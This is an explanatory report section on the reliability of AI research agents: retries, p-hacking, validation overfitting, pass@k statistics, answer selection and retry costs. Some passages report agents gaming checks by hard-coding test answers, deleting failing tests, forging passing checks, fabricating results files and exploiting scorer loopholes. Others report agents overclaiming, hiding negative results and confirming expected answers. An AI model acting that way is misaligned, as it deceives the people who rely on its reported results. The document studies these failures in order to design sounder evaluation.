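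A common protection against duplicates is an idempotency key, a unique label attached to a request so that the receiving service can recognise and ignore repeats. In a test called LIMBO, which Wang and colleagues cite, putting a key on every write cut the share of duplicates from 28% to 4%. But in *UndoBench* (2026), keys reduced the share of trials with duplicated effects only from 53.3% to 45.4%. Recovery rose from 42.8% to 53.5%, counting only tasks that the agents had completed when nothing went wrong. Across all the methods tested, agents completed 83.5% of tasks without a fault, but recovered in just 46.7% of those once the researchers injected a fault.

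The result may be weaker because a language model rewrites its request on every attempt. Wang and colleagues point out that the second request may differ in wording or form from the first, so a key derived from the original text won't match. The harness can avoid this by giving the intended payment a key before the model writes any request, and reusing that key on every retry.

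## When repeating an experiment produces a false success

Rerunning a crashed script is fairly safe, because a script with a misspelt column name can't succeed by luck. Rerunning an experiment is riskier, because measurements vary and a second run may give a better number although nothing has improved. A poor result may also be correct. If doctors' notes don't help predict hospital readmissions, an agent that keeps testing them until they seem to help has replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

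Suppose the notes don't help, and each test wrongly finds an effect 5% of the time. The agent's first result is then right with probability p = 0.95. But if the agent retries after every negative result and accepts any positive one, it rejects all its correct results (f = 1) and none of its wrong ones (c = 0). The retry formula with false alarms then gives s = 0. With unlimited retries, the agent always ends with the wrong answer, after 20 attempts on average.

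### How luck adds up

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time. If an agent runs ten independent tests of an effect that doesn't exist, the chance that all ten come out negative is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The other 40% of the time, the agent gets at least one false positive it could report.

An agent can also get a false success by picking the best of several scores, as in the earlier example of 20 models tested on the same patients. This can happen even if the agent only retrains the same model, because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, which depend on a number called the seed. Suppose the hospital model's accuracy averages 85% over many seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten runs will average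 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or about 85.8%. If an agent runs an old method once and an equally good new method ten times, the best new run will beat the old run 91% of the time, because each of the eleven runs is equally likely to have the highest score.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level | Average lead of the best run over the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 |
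| 3 | 14% | 0.85 standard deviations |
| 5 | 23% | 1.16 |
| 10 | 40% | 1.54 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.87 |
| 100 | 99% | 2.51 |

Keeping the best run can still be sensible. If half the variance between runs comes from real differences between the trained models and half from measurement noise, about half of the best run's lead is real. The agent can give the hospital that model, but it should expect an accuracy of about 85.4% and should not treat the lead as evidence that the new method beats the old one.

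Benchmarks can contain the same bias. *FML-bench* (2025) gives each research agent three independent rounds and reports the best of the three results on the test data. This favours erratic agents, because the best of three runs is further above the average when the runs vary more.

### Choosing the best attempt by its validation score

Agents such as AIDE routinely make this kind of selection because they submit the program with the highest validation score. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes how repeated scoring on one validation set can open a gap between the validation score and performance on new data, for the same reason that reusing a test file does.

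Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues measured this gap in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (2025), using 22 Kaggle competitions from *MLE-bench* (2024). MLE-bench awards medals according to each competition's private leaderboard, because competitors' entries sometimes overfit the public one. Judged by its validation scores, AIDE appeared to earn more and more medals over 24 hours, but its results on the test data levelled off and then fell slightly.

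The researchers then gave four agents access to test scores, which agents normally can't see. When the agents used these instead of validation scores to pick their final program, their medal rates rose by 9 to 13 percentage points, from below 50%. Using test scores throughout the search raised the rates by 9.4 to 16.6 points. The final choice accounted for all of this gain for two of the agents and more than 60% of it for the other two. Submitting the wrong program therefore did more harm than searching in the wrong direction. Submitting the three programs with the best validation scores and counting the best result recovered about 10 points.

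Selection bias inflates these gains. When an agent picks the program with the highest test score out of many, part of that score is luck, so a method that chooses without seeing the test scores could not recover all of the 9 to 13 points.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) attributes the decline mainly to unreliable measurement. In the older set-up, each program splits the data in its own way and reports its own score. A program that happens to get an easy split scores well, and the agent builds on it. Bugs can do more damage. In some runs, faulty evaluation code returned a perfect score whatever the data, so no later program could score higher and progress stopped.

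Their harness calculates every score in a process separate from the agent. Before the search starts, it sets aside 10% of the labelled data for scoring attempts and another 10% for choosing the final program. The agent never sees the labels in either part.

The researchers tested this on 30 Kaggle competitions and measured percentile rank, roughly the share of human competitors an agent beats. Agents that scored themselves averaged 56.8% after 24 hours and 56.3% after 72, while agents with hidden scoring averaged 71.8% and 76.0%. Hambardzumyan and colleagues report gains of 13.0 and 18.4 points, slightly less than these averages imply.

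Choosing the final program with the data used during the search worked almost as well as choosing it with untouched data. This suggests that the agents had not overfitted the search data, although the researchers warn that agents with more computing power might. The experiment changed the splits, the visibility of the labels and the scoring process all at once, so we can't tell from it how much each change contributed.

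Newer models also keep making real progress when they can check their validation score as often as they like. In September 2026, the company Bespoke Labs published *AutoResearchExam*, which gave models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 24 hours on each of 29 tasks and hid the test scores. Average test scores rose throughout. Models that submitted more often did not do better (the correlation across models was weakly negative, at −0.26). But in one run by Claude Fable 5.1, the test score fell when the agent switched to a program with a better validation score. Bespoke Labs caution that a gap between the two scores doesn't prove overfitting, because the test examples may be harder.

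### Searching analyses for a significant result

An analyst can usually defend many different choices about which patients to exclude and which variables to control for. Adjusting these choices until a test becomes significant is called p-hacking. When all the analyses use the same data, their results are correlated, so the ten-test calculation overstates the chance of a false positive, but that chance is still above 5%. People have long done this, but an agent can try a hundred analyses in the time a person takes to try a few.

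Using language models to label data gives researchers more choices. For example, a model might read doctors' notes and record whether each patient lives alone, so that the researcher can test whether those patients return more often. Each combination of model and prompt produces slightly different labels. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reports that a researcher can often reach a wanted conclusion by choosing among these combinations, even when using only the best-performing models.

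False findings can also arise without a search. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) separates analysts who lack the skill to find the truth from those who let something other than the evidence shape their conclusion. Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) studied the lack of skill in *Fisher-R1*. Agents given a hypothesis and a dataset often reached wrong conclusions through subtle inference errors, even though their code ran correctly. Training an agent with reinforcement learning on problems with known answers made it substantially more reliable.

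The blog post *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026) summarises evidence on the second problem. In one study, when the prompt suggested the expected answer, the coding agent Codex correctly identified 74.1% of the findings that reproduced, up from 62.1%, but only 60% of those that did not, down from 90%. The prompt apparently made the agent more likely to confirm a finding, whether or not it was true. In a companion study, similar wording raised the share of verdicts supporting a hypothesis from 10% to 90%. According to the post, the agent's statistical analysis stayed the same and only its choice of which results to report changed, so checking the calculations would not have caught the problem.

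### Repairs that remove the warning and leave the error

An agent can also reach a false success by defeating the check that revealed the problem. Suppose the harness tests the hospital agent's splitting code on three sample patients. The agent could write code that recognises those three, returns the expected answer for them, and splits every other table by row. The test would pass, but the bad split would remain and the test could no longer detect it. Agents in the studies described earlier similarly deleted a failing test script, forged a passing check or made up a results file.

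Retries make such false repairs more likely, especially on hard tasks. Let h be the chance that an attempt solves the problem honestly and g the chance that it passes the check by exploiting it. If the agent tries until something passes, the share of its successes that are false is

g / (g + h).

With h = 20% and g = 2%, one success in eleven is false. On a harder task where h is also 2%, half of the successes are false. A single attempt at that task has a 2% chance of producing a false success, and allowing up to twenty attempts raises that to 28%.

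*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reports four cases in which agents exploited the program that scored them. In Ganesan's system, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 each spend up to an hour on a scientific or engineering problem, and later agents build on the highest-scoring solutions.

| Task | What the agent submitted | How Ganesan corrected the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Build the smallest model that adds two ten-digit numbers | A model with "one parameter", made by rewriting four of its five weights as constants in the code | Counted constants that act as weights |
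| Find a larger error-correcting code for seven quantum bits | A larger code that didn't work, whose partial credit (0.813) beat the score of a smaller one that did (0.80) | Gave partial credit only to codes that nearly work |
| Find planets in records of stars' brightness | Glitches in the data, including dips of 500% to 1,200%, although a planet can't block more than 100% of a star's light | Added physical limits and tests for glitches |
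| The same search, with the corrected scorer | 240 single dips and 39 pairs of dips, which earned credit without a cap | Required at least three dips and capped the rest |

In two of the four cases, the agents had described the exploit before Ganesan found it in the scores. When asked what a reviewer might object to, the agents that built the adding model pointed out that the constants could count as hidden weights. An agent searching for planets wrote in its notebook that the uncapped categories offered extra credit, and then used those categories.

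Agents also reported Ganesan's own mistakes. Two told him that a checking program he had supplied crashed because he had left placeholders in it, and another found that two of his benchmark files were identical. He concludes that reading agents' notebooks is an easy way to detect problems. But reading them would not have revealed two of the four exploits, and he did not search the records systematically for others.

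The exploits inflated the system's apparent progress. Of 104 runs, 39 beat the solution they started from, but eight of those owed some or all of their gain to flaws in a scorer that Ganesan later corrected.

He credits hidden data and testing each scorer on known good and bad cases, rather than better instructions to the agents, with keeping the results reliable. Hidden data exposes a solution that fits the noise in the visible data, but a scorer that rewards the wrong thing will reward it on hidden data too. On his problems with an exact checker, such as the quantum code, the hidden score came from running the same checker again, so it would have rewarded the same exploit. In the first planet search, the agents' list of finds earned 77.5 credits on hidden data under the original rules and 21.75 under the corrected ones.

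A faulty scorer can also reject a real success. In one run, an agent wrote its own scorer and reversed the scale, so a solution that broke the existing record would have scored below it. None of the system's automatic checks detected the error, which did no harm only because the search found no record-breaking solution.

### What the remedies cost

Using held-out data only once guards against leakage, but it leaves less data for training, 20% fewer labelled examples in the AIRA2 experiments. The resulting estimate may also be less precise than researchers expect. With 1,000 held-out patients and a true accuracy of 85%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, which is larger than many improvements. Halving that error takes four times as many patients. The same data also can't be used to make a second choice, because exposing test data is hard to undo.

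The agent could fix a stopping rule in advance by committing to ten tests and counting a result only if it passes at the 0.5% level. This keeps the chance of any false positive just under 5%, but the agent will miss more real effects. An experiment that would detect a real effect 80% of the time at the 5% level detects it only 50% of the time at the 0.5% level, and getting back to 80% takes about 70% more data.

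A written commitment is also weak if the agent can try everything before making it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) argues that traditional preregistration can't protect studies that rely on language models. The alternative in its title is to register the analysis for a model that doesn't exist yet, so nobody can try the analysis on it beforehand, though researchers would have to wait for that model.

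If a report includes every attempt, readers can see that only one test in ten was positive and judge the result accordingly. Logging takes almost no computing time because the harness can record each run as it happens, but somebody has to read the log. The log shouldn't come from the agent, because 78% of the runs in AutoResearchEval overclaimed or hid negative results. Ganesan's system records every command itself instead of relying on the agents' accounts. For studies that use language models to label data, *Large Language Model Hacking* recommends registering every combination of model and prompt and reporting all the results.

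After ten exploratory runs, the agent can repeat the best set-up with five new seeds and report only the average of those five. This takes 50% more computing time and removes the 1.54 standard deviations of luck that come from picking the best of ten runs. Significance tests need to be repeated on fresh data. If the agent must confirm its first positive result this way, its chance of a false claim falls from 40% to about 2%, but a real effect that each test detects 80% of the time will fail the repeat one time in five.

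Repeating an experiment doesn't remove an error that every run shares. The bad split in the hospital task inflates the accuracy under every seed, so five matching results would make the inflated figure look more trustworthy. The wrong statistical method that Miao and colleagues warn about would still be wrong on new data.

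## What success in several attempts says about repairable errors

Repeating a task shows what kind of errors an agent makes, though a researcher who keeps only the best result can be misled. If a new attempt often succeeds after an earlier one failed, many of the agent's errors are accidents. If every attempt fails, the agent probably has the same misconception each time or lacks something the task needs, so trying again won't help.

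### Success in at least one of k attempts

Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt solves a task, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. The attempts have to be independent, so each starts from the original files with an empty context. If an agent solves a particular task with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The figure for a benchmark is the average of this over its tasks.

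Nobody knows p, so researchers run n attempts at a task and count the successes, c. (In this section c is a count, not detection coverage.) Putting c/n into the formula in place of p gives a figure that is too low on average, because pass@k rises steeply at first and then flattens, so an underestimate of p costs more than an equal overestimate adds. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, use an unbiased estimate that Mark Chen and colleagues published in 2021:

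pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. With five attempts, one success and k = 3, there are ten ways to choose three attempts, and four of them miss the success, so the estimate is 60%. Using 1/5 for p would have given 49%. The formula works only when k is no larger than n.

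### What the gap measures

Three agents can have the same pass@1 and very different values of pass@k.

| Chance of success on each task | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on every task | 50% | 75% | 99.6% |
| Spread evenly between 0% and 100% | 50% | 67% | 89% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 0% on the other half | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the top row, a second attempt rescues half of the failures. In the bottom row it rescues none, because the agent fails only on tasks that it always fails. The gap between pass@1 and pass@k therefore depends on how much the success rate varies from task to task. For two attempts the relation is exact. If the average success rate is a and its variance across tasks is V, then

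pass@2 − pass@1 = a(1 − a) − V.

For a given average success rate, the more success rates vary between tasks, the less an agent gains from trying again. Retrying a single step has the same problem, because a share m of errors recurs on every attempt. A large gain from repeating whole runs means that m is small.

The gap doesn't show why an error recurs. Brown and colleagues had the model Llama-3-70B-Instruct answer each of 128 school mathematics problems 10,000 times. Every answer was marked wrong on only one problem, and the reference answer to that problem was incorrect.

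### Gains on real tasks

The table compares measured gains with those that would occur if every task had the same chance of success. Its Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified figures come from *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026). The MLE-bench row gives the share of Kaggle competitions in which the agent won a medal, as the benchmark's creators reported in 2024.

| Tasks | Agent | Attempts (k) | pass@1 | pass@k | pass@k with no spread |
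|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 5 | 15.9% | 29.6% | 58% |
| SWE-bench Lite | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 250 | 15.9% | 56% | 100% |
| MLE-bench | AIDE with o1-preview | 8 | 16.9% | 34.1% | 77% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Three models, one attempt each | 3 | 76.1% | 84.4% | 99% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GPT-5.5 | 5 | 83.1% | 92.1% | over 99.9% |

Every measured gain is well below the last column, so success rates must vary widely from task to task. On MLE-bench, eight attempts doubled the medal rate, but the agent still won no medal in about two thirds of the competitions. The systems in the top three rows date from 2024, and later agents win more medals, so the absolute rates are out of date, but the same pattern appears with GPT-5.5.

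The Terminal-Bench row allows a rough estimate of how many failures recur. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so five attempts at each make 445 runs, of which about 75 failed. GPT-5.5 solved 82 tasks at least once. The seven it never solved account for 35 failed runs, or nearly half. The rest were on tasks it solved in another attempt. But five attempts can't show that a task is beyond the agent, because an agent that solves a task 20% of the time will still fail five times in a row about a third of the time.

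Errors that recur for one agent often don't recur for others. Kwok and colleagues pooled the runs of every agent on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard and found at least one success on all but one of the tasks (98.9%). Even when they pooled three models on SWE-bench Verified, all three failed on 15.6% of the problems, which accounted for about two thirds of all the failures.

Some later attempts may succeed only because an unreliable test passed a wrong answer. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that could both pass and fail the same solution. Given enough attempts, such tests pass some wrong answers. Their results were similar when they excluded those problems.

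### Why each further attempt helps less

Brown and colleagues ran up to 10,000 attempts per problem on mathematics and programming tasks. Success kept rising over that whole range, but slowly, roughly following a power law. This is odd, because the chance that every attempt at a single task fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, which is much faster than a power law.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain it by the spread of success rates. Suppose that among hard tasks the density of tasks with success rate p is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹, with a constant C, so that a smaller b means more tasks with tiny success rates. The share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)ᵏ, which is close to the average of e^(−kp). For large k, this comes to

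unsolved share ≈ C Γ(b) k⁻ᵇ,

where Γ is the gamma function, a constant for any given b. After k attempts the agent has solved most tasks with a success rate well above 1/k, and what remains is a shrinking pile of harder and harder ones. Under mild conditions the result also holds in reverse, so a power law in the totals implies this pile-up of very hard tasks.

The exponent b determines by what factor the number of attempts must grow to halve the unsolved share. The factor is two when b = 1, as with the evenly spread rates in the first table, four when b = 0.5, and sixteen when b = 0.25. Schaeffer and colleagues checked the explanation on answers from the Pythia family of small models to 128 competition mathematics problems. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with more attempts, the average across problems fell as a power law, and the distribution of success rates had the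 predicted shape near zero.

Whether an error recurs on every attempt depends partly on how many attempts are made. Pythia-160M solved 0.27% of these problems in one attempt and 57% in 10,000 attempts. A researcher who has time for only three attempts at a day-long experiment would have to count nearly all problems like these as out of reach.

### Predicting pass@k from a few attempts

Day-long experiments are impractical to repeat hundreds of times, so it would help to estimate pass@k for a large k from a small sample. The simplest method draws a straight line through the measured values on logarithmic axes and extends it. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the resulting estimates are often badly wrong, and sometimes exceed 100%. The values for different k all come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent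 measurements, and the power law that the line assumes appears only at large k, where a small sample has no data.

Their own method estimates the spread directly. It assumes that the per-task success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. It then finds the α and β that make the observed counts of successes most likely. The share of tasks unsolved after k attempts follows by multiplying k fractions:

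β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1).

If the fit gives α = 0.5 and β = 1.5, for example, pass@1 is 25% and pass@10 is 66%. If every task had a 25% chance of success on each attempt, pass@10 would be 94%.

Kazdan and colleagues also divide attempts unevenly among tasks. They always give the next attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far, because distinguishing a 25% success rate from a 75% one hardly matters at large k, while distinguishing 1% from 0.01% matters a great deal. They tested predictions for up to 1,000 attempts against a record of 10,000 attempts per problem, and their method's predictions were the most accurate across models and datasets.

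A beta curve always predicts that success approaches 100% with enough attempts, so the forecast will be too high if some tasks are impossible for the agent. The method also assumes that each attempt is independent of earlier ones. Kazdan and colleagues point out that this excludes attempts in which a model reflects on its last failure or repairs code using error messages, and most agents do both.

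### Choosing the successful attempt

Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. Someone still has to pick that attempt without knowing the answer, so pass@k is an upper bound on the success rate from repeated attempts. Repeated attempts can reach that bound when the task comes with a reliable check, such as a complete set of tests. The hospital task has no such check, because nobody knows the right readmission model in advance.

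Brown and colleagues measured how far below the bound ordinary selection can fall. On the competition mathematics problems, the chance that Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. The best result from selecting an answer by majority vote or with a separate scoring model was 40.5% with 100 attempts and 41.4% with 10,000. A majority vote picks the most common answer, so it misses a right answer that turns up once in a thousand attempts.

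A judge's acceptances are also less reliable when successes are rare. Suppose a judge rejects 90% of wrong attempts and 10% of right ones. An attempt it accepts is right 90% of the time if half of the attempts at a task are right, but only 8% of the time if one in a hundred is. Selection is therefore weakest on the tasks that account for most of the growth in pass@k at large k.

Scout, the small model that Rahman and colleagues trained on their human labels, is an attempt at a better selector. It has 4 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. They first trained it on 1,904 trajectories in which people had marked each step right or wrong, each paired with an analysis that another model had written to match the marks. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding Scout when its verdicts agreed with the labels. On a failed run, they multiplied the share of right steps Scout recognised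 by the share of wrong steps it caught. A model that calls every step right scores zero under this rule, whereas averaging the two shares would give it 50%. They also added a smaller reward for a correct verdict on the whole run.

Scout estimates the probability that each of several attempts is correct and chooses the most probable one. The table compares it with two general-purpose models that chose from the same attempts, five per task on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and three on SWE-bench Verified. The single-attempt figures are for an agent that uses Claude Opus 4.6.

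| Selection method | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt, no selection | 81.8% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash chooses | 80.9% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro chooses | 84.3% | 75.8% |
| Scout chooses | 90.2% | 78.0% |

The gain on Terminal-Bench is large for such a small model, though it probably helped that most of Scout's training data came from terminal tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the gain is 2.4 points over Claude Opus 4.6 but only 1.2 over an agent with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which solved 76.8% in a single attempt. BixBench, the set of biological data analyses, is a better guide to unfamiliar work because Rahman and colleagues kept it out of training entirely. With 16 attempts per task to choose from, Scout raised success there from 50.1% to 53.2%. That gain is small, and these tasks are the closest to the hospital project.

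Kwok and colleagues, who supplied the Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench attempts for Rahman's test, report in their own paper the highest score that choosing among those attempts could reach. On Terminal-Bench, a single attempt solved 83.1% of tasks and their selector solved 86.5%. Oracle selection, which picks a successful attempt whenever one exists, would have solved 92.1%. The selector therefore gained three tasks out of a possible eight. On SWE-bench Verified the figures were 76.1%, 78.2% and 84.4%, so the selector achieved about a quarter of the possible gain. Scout chose from a different set of Terminal-Bench attempts, so 92.1% is not the highest score it could have reached.

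Choosing between attempts is hard because a model judge often gives them the same score. An ordinary judge, which reports one score per attempt, did so in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench. The selector from Kwok and colleagues has Gemini 2.5 Flash compare two attempts, then breaks ties by averaging the possible scores for each attempt, weighted by the probability the model assigns to them. In one task, an agent had to write a faster version of a slow database query. In the successful attempt, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs. In the failed attempt, it built a new database and never checked that the outputs matched. An ordinary judge scored the attempts equally in 88 of 100 trials, while the averaged score put the successful one ahead in 77 of 100.

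Even with repeated scoring and several criteria, the model preferred the successful attempt to a failed one only about 78% of the time. If only one of five attempts were right and the comparisons were independent, the right one would beat all four others about 37% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick and 100% for a perfect selector.

Checkers that do more than read an attempt can take longer than the attempt itself. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a checker that replays an attempt's commands to rebuild the machine's final state, then tests it. This takes tens of minutes for an attempt that took about three minutes.

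### A new attempt or a repair

The table compares fresh attempts with repair inside a run by applying the retry formulas to an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time. It assumes that errors are independent and that someone always picks a successful attempt when there is one.

| Approach | 20 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no repair | 36% | under 0.01% |
| Eight attempts, no repair | 97% | 0.03% |
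| One attempt that notices 80% of errors and retries without limit | 81% | 12% |
| Eight attempts, each with that repair | nearly 100% | 65% |

On the short task, eight fresh attempts beat repair. On the long task they barely help, because each has almost no chance of succeeding, and a 50% chance of at least one success would take about 20,000 of them. Repair raises each attempt's chance of success enough for repeated attempts to help, and the last row shows that the two are worth combining.

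In real agents, repair and fresh attempts also resolve different errors. A fresh attempt would usually repeat the outdated LightGBM argument that GPT-5-mini kept using, so the error would count as recurring under pass@k, although a note with the right replacement is usually enough to prevent it. By contrast, an agent that overwrites the admissions table without a backup cannot restore the data, but a new attempt starts with an intact copy. The gap between pass@1 and pass@k therefore reflects the errors that a fresh start avoids, and is a poor estimate of which errors an agent can repair.

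An early false belief falls between these cases, because an agent may hold it for a whole run but not form it in the next run. This may be one reason mixing repairs with fresh rewrites worked best in Cai and colleagues' harness.

### Voting on every step

Repetition can also work for a single step. The million-step task mentioned earlier was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes at least 1,048,575 moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that a system called MAKER finished it without a mistake. According to *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), MAKER makes each move a separate subtask and asks a model for it repeatedly until one answer leads the others by a fixed number of votes.

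Let d be the lead that an answer needs to win. If each vote is right with probability p and all wrong votes agree with one another, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

pᵈ / (pᵈ + (1 − p)ᵈ).

With p = 0.99 and a lead of three, the vote goes wrong about once in a million steps, so the whole puzzle would be solved correctly 34% of the time. With a lead of four, the vote goes wrong about once in 100 million steps, and the puzzle would be solved correctly 99% of the time. Each extra vote of lead divides the error rate by about p/(1 − p), here 99. The lead therefore only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps, which is why a million steps is feasible.

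MAKER accepted an answer once it led by three votes. After the first three rounds of voting, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially, as the theory predicts, though a few moves needed many more votes than the rest. MAKER also solved the puzzle with a simpler rule, in which the first answer to collect a set number of votes wins.

The method depends on several conditions that the puzzle meets and most research doesn't:

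- Someone can divide the task in advance into steps that a model can answer separately. In the puzzle, the current position and a short rule determine the next move.
- Two answers to the same step are easy to compare. Two moves are identical or different, but two training scripts can differ in every line and do the same thing.
- The right answer is more common than any single wrong one.
- Wrong answers are mostly unrelated, so they don't gather votes together.
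- The system votes before it acts, because a vote can't undo a move that has already deleted something.

Of these, the two about wrong answers matter most for silent errors. Suppose the model in the hospital task proposes splitting the data by row, which is wrong, 60% of the time and by patient 40% of the time. If it votes until one option leads by three, the wrong split wins 77% of the time. Voting favors the model's most common answer, so it removes occasional slips but makes errors caused by a misconception more frequent.

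### Success in every attempt

Pass@k suits problems where one correct solution is enough and can be recognised. A hospital that has an agent update its readmission model every month, with nobody checking, needs every update to be right. The measure for that is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. For a single task with independent attempts, pass^k equals pᵏ, the same formula as for a chain of k steps under the serial model.

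The three agents with a pass@1 of 50% rank in the reverse order on this measure. Pass^8 is 0.4% for the agent with an even chance on every task, 11% for the one with evenly spread success rates, and 50% for the one that always solves the same half of the tasks. When success rates vary more between tasks, repeated attempts recover fewer failures, but the agent is more predictable. With two attempts, pass@2 is higher than pass@1 by a(1 − a) − V, and pass^2 is lower than pass@1 by the same amount.

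*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a result from τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers. GPT-4o completed 61% of the retail tasks in a single attempt but succeeded in all eight attempts on only 25%. If it had a 61% chance on every task, it would have succeeded all eight times on only about 2% of them, so it must have solved some tasks almost every time. A company that could identify those tasks in advance could give them to the agent and leave the rest to its staff.

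Khanal and colleagues tested ten open models on 396 tasks that would take a person anywhere from under five minutes to more than two hours. Each model attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses. For the strongest models, the variance of success rates across tasks was at least 2.4 times as large on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours as on the shortest ones. For middling models the ratio was at most 1.3. A likely reason is that a strong model solves nearly all of the short tasks, which leaves little room for variation, but solves some long tasks dependably and others hardly ever. With only three attempts per task, part of the measured variance is due to chance. The study also found that ranking the models by reliability gave a noticeably different order from ranking them by capability, so the model with the best score on a single attempt may not be the most reliable for a job that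 must be done repeatedly.

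## What retries cost in compute and time

An agent given eight fresh attempts can solve a task that it usually fails in one, but the failed attempts also use compute and time. How much they use depends on how much work the agent repeats after each error.

### Checking often or only at the end

Suppose a task has n steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p. If a perfect check follows every step, the agent repeats only the steps it gets wrong. Each step takes 1/p attempts on average, so the whole task takes n/p steps on average. If the only check comes at the end, the agent has to repeat the whole task until it gets every step right in the same run. That takes 1/pⁿ runs on average, or n/pⁿ steps.

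If each step independently has a 95% chance of success, an agent that checks every step and retries failures needs an average of 21 steps to finish a 20-step task. An agent that checks only at the end and starts over after any failure needs 56. For a 200-step task, the averages are 211 steps with checks after every step and 5.7 million with a check only at the end.

An agent that notices each error at once may still start over, perhaps because it saved no progress. It then needs (1/pⁿ − 1)/(1 − p) steps, which is 36 for the short task and about 570,000 for the long one. On a long task, noticing errors quickly helps little unless the agent can also return to the last good step.

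Checks cost something too. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, work out the cost when an agent checks its work every k steps and, after an error, goes back to the last check. If a check costs as much as v steps, the expected cost is

(n/k) × (k + v) / pᵏ.

Suppose an agent checks its work after every k steps of an n-step task and redoes those k steps if the check fails. If each step succeeds with probability p and a check costs v times as much as a step, each attempt at a segment costs as much as k + v steps, and each of the n/k segments needs 1/pᵏ attempts on average. In tests, GPT-6 Astra's yes-or-no check of a step cost 0.874 times as much as the step. With this v and p = 0.95, a 20-step task costs the equivalent of 39 steps if the agent checks after every step, 30 if it checks after every fourth, 36 if it checks after every tenth, and 58 if it checks only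 at the end.

The researchers used the formula to choose a policy for chains of 16 arithmetic steps, on which the model made an error 4.9% of the time per step. The best policy under the formula was to check every four steps. On 100 new chains, this policy also used the fewest steps of those that met the reliability target, and the number it used matched the forecast of 25.2. But the check relied on a program that worked out the correct rule for a whole segment. The researchers did not count the resources this program used, and an agent that prepares hospital data does not have such a program.

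### What a deadline allows

Under a fixed time limit, the length of each attempt determines how many the agent can make. If the hospital agent has 24 hours and a training run takes six, it can make four attempts. If each run has a 60% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.4⁴, or 97%. This assumes that the agent notices every failure and that the runs fail independently.

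If the agent notices only 80% of its failures and accepts the rest as successes, the chance of a correct result falls to 87%. The chance also falls when success rates vary between tasks, as pass@k does. If the agent has a 90% chance of success per attempt on half of the tasks and a 30% chance on the other half, four attempts solve only 88% of them.

The later an agent notices a failure, the fewer attempts it has time for. If it notices each failure d hours after starting a run, it can start a new run every d hours as long as six hours remain.

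| Time until the agent notices a failed run | Attempts in 24 hours | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 19 | over 99.9% |
| 3 hours | 7 | 99.8% |
| 6 hours | 4 | 97% |
| 8 hours | 3 | 94% |
| 12 hours | 2 | 84% |
| 20 hours | 1 | 60% |

The agent in the last row finds the error while writing its report, too late to train again. Agents often find errors late. In the failed terminal runs described earlier, most of the work came after the decisive error.

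Some agents fail only because they run out of steps. On *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44.5% of the tasks perfectly with a limit of 100 steps and 76.5% with a limit of 200. At 200 steps, 14.5% of its runs still reached the limit.

Repairs use the same budget as the rest of the task. *SkillHorizon* (2026) gave a larger budget to runs that had failed a check within their standard allowance. Task success rose from 13.6% to 70.8% in the 64K workload band, but only from 5.3% to 27.4% in the 1M band. Within seven further checks, agents repaired 87.9% of their failed goals in the 64K band and 73.0% in the 1M band. Longer tasks therefore need more spare budget, and the extra budget helps them less.

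### Running attempts in parallel

If the hospital agent has four machines, it can start all four runs at once and finish in six hours, with the same 97% chance of at least one success. But this always uses 24 machine-hours, while running the attempts one after another and stopping at the first success takes 1.6 runs, or 9.7 machine-hours, on average. Running all four at once also means someone has to check four results instead of one or two.

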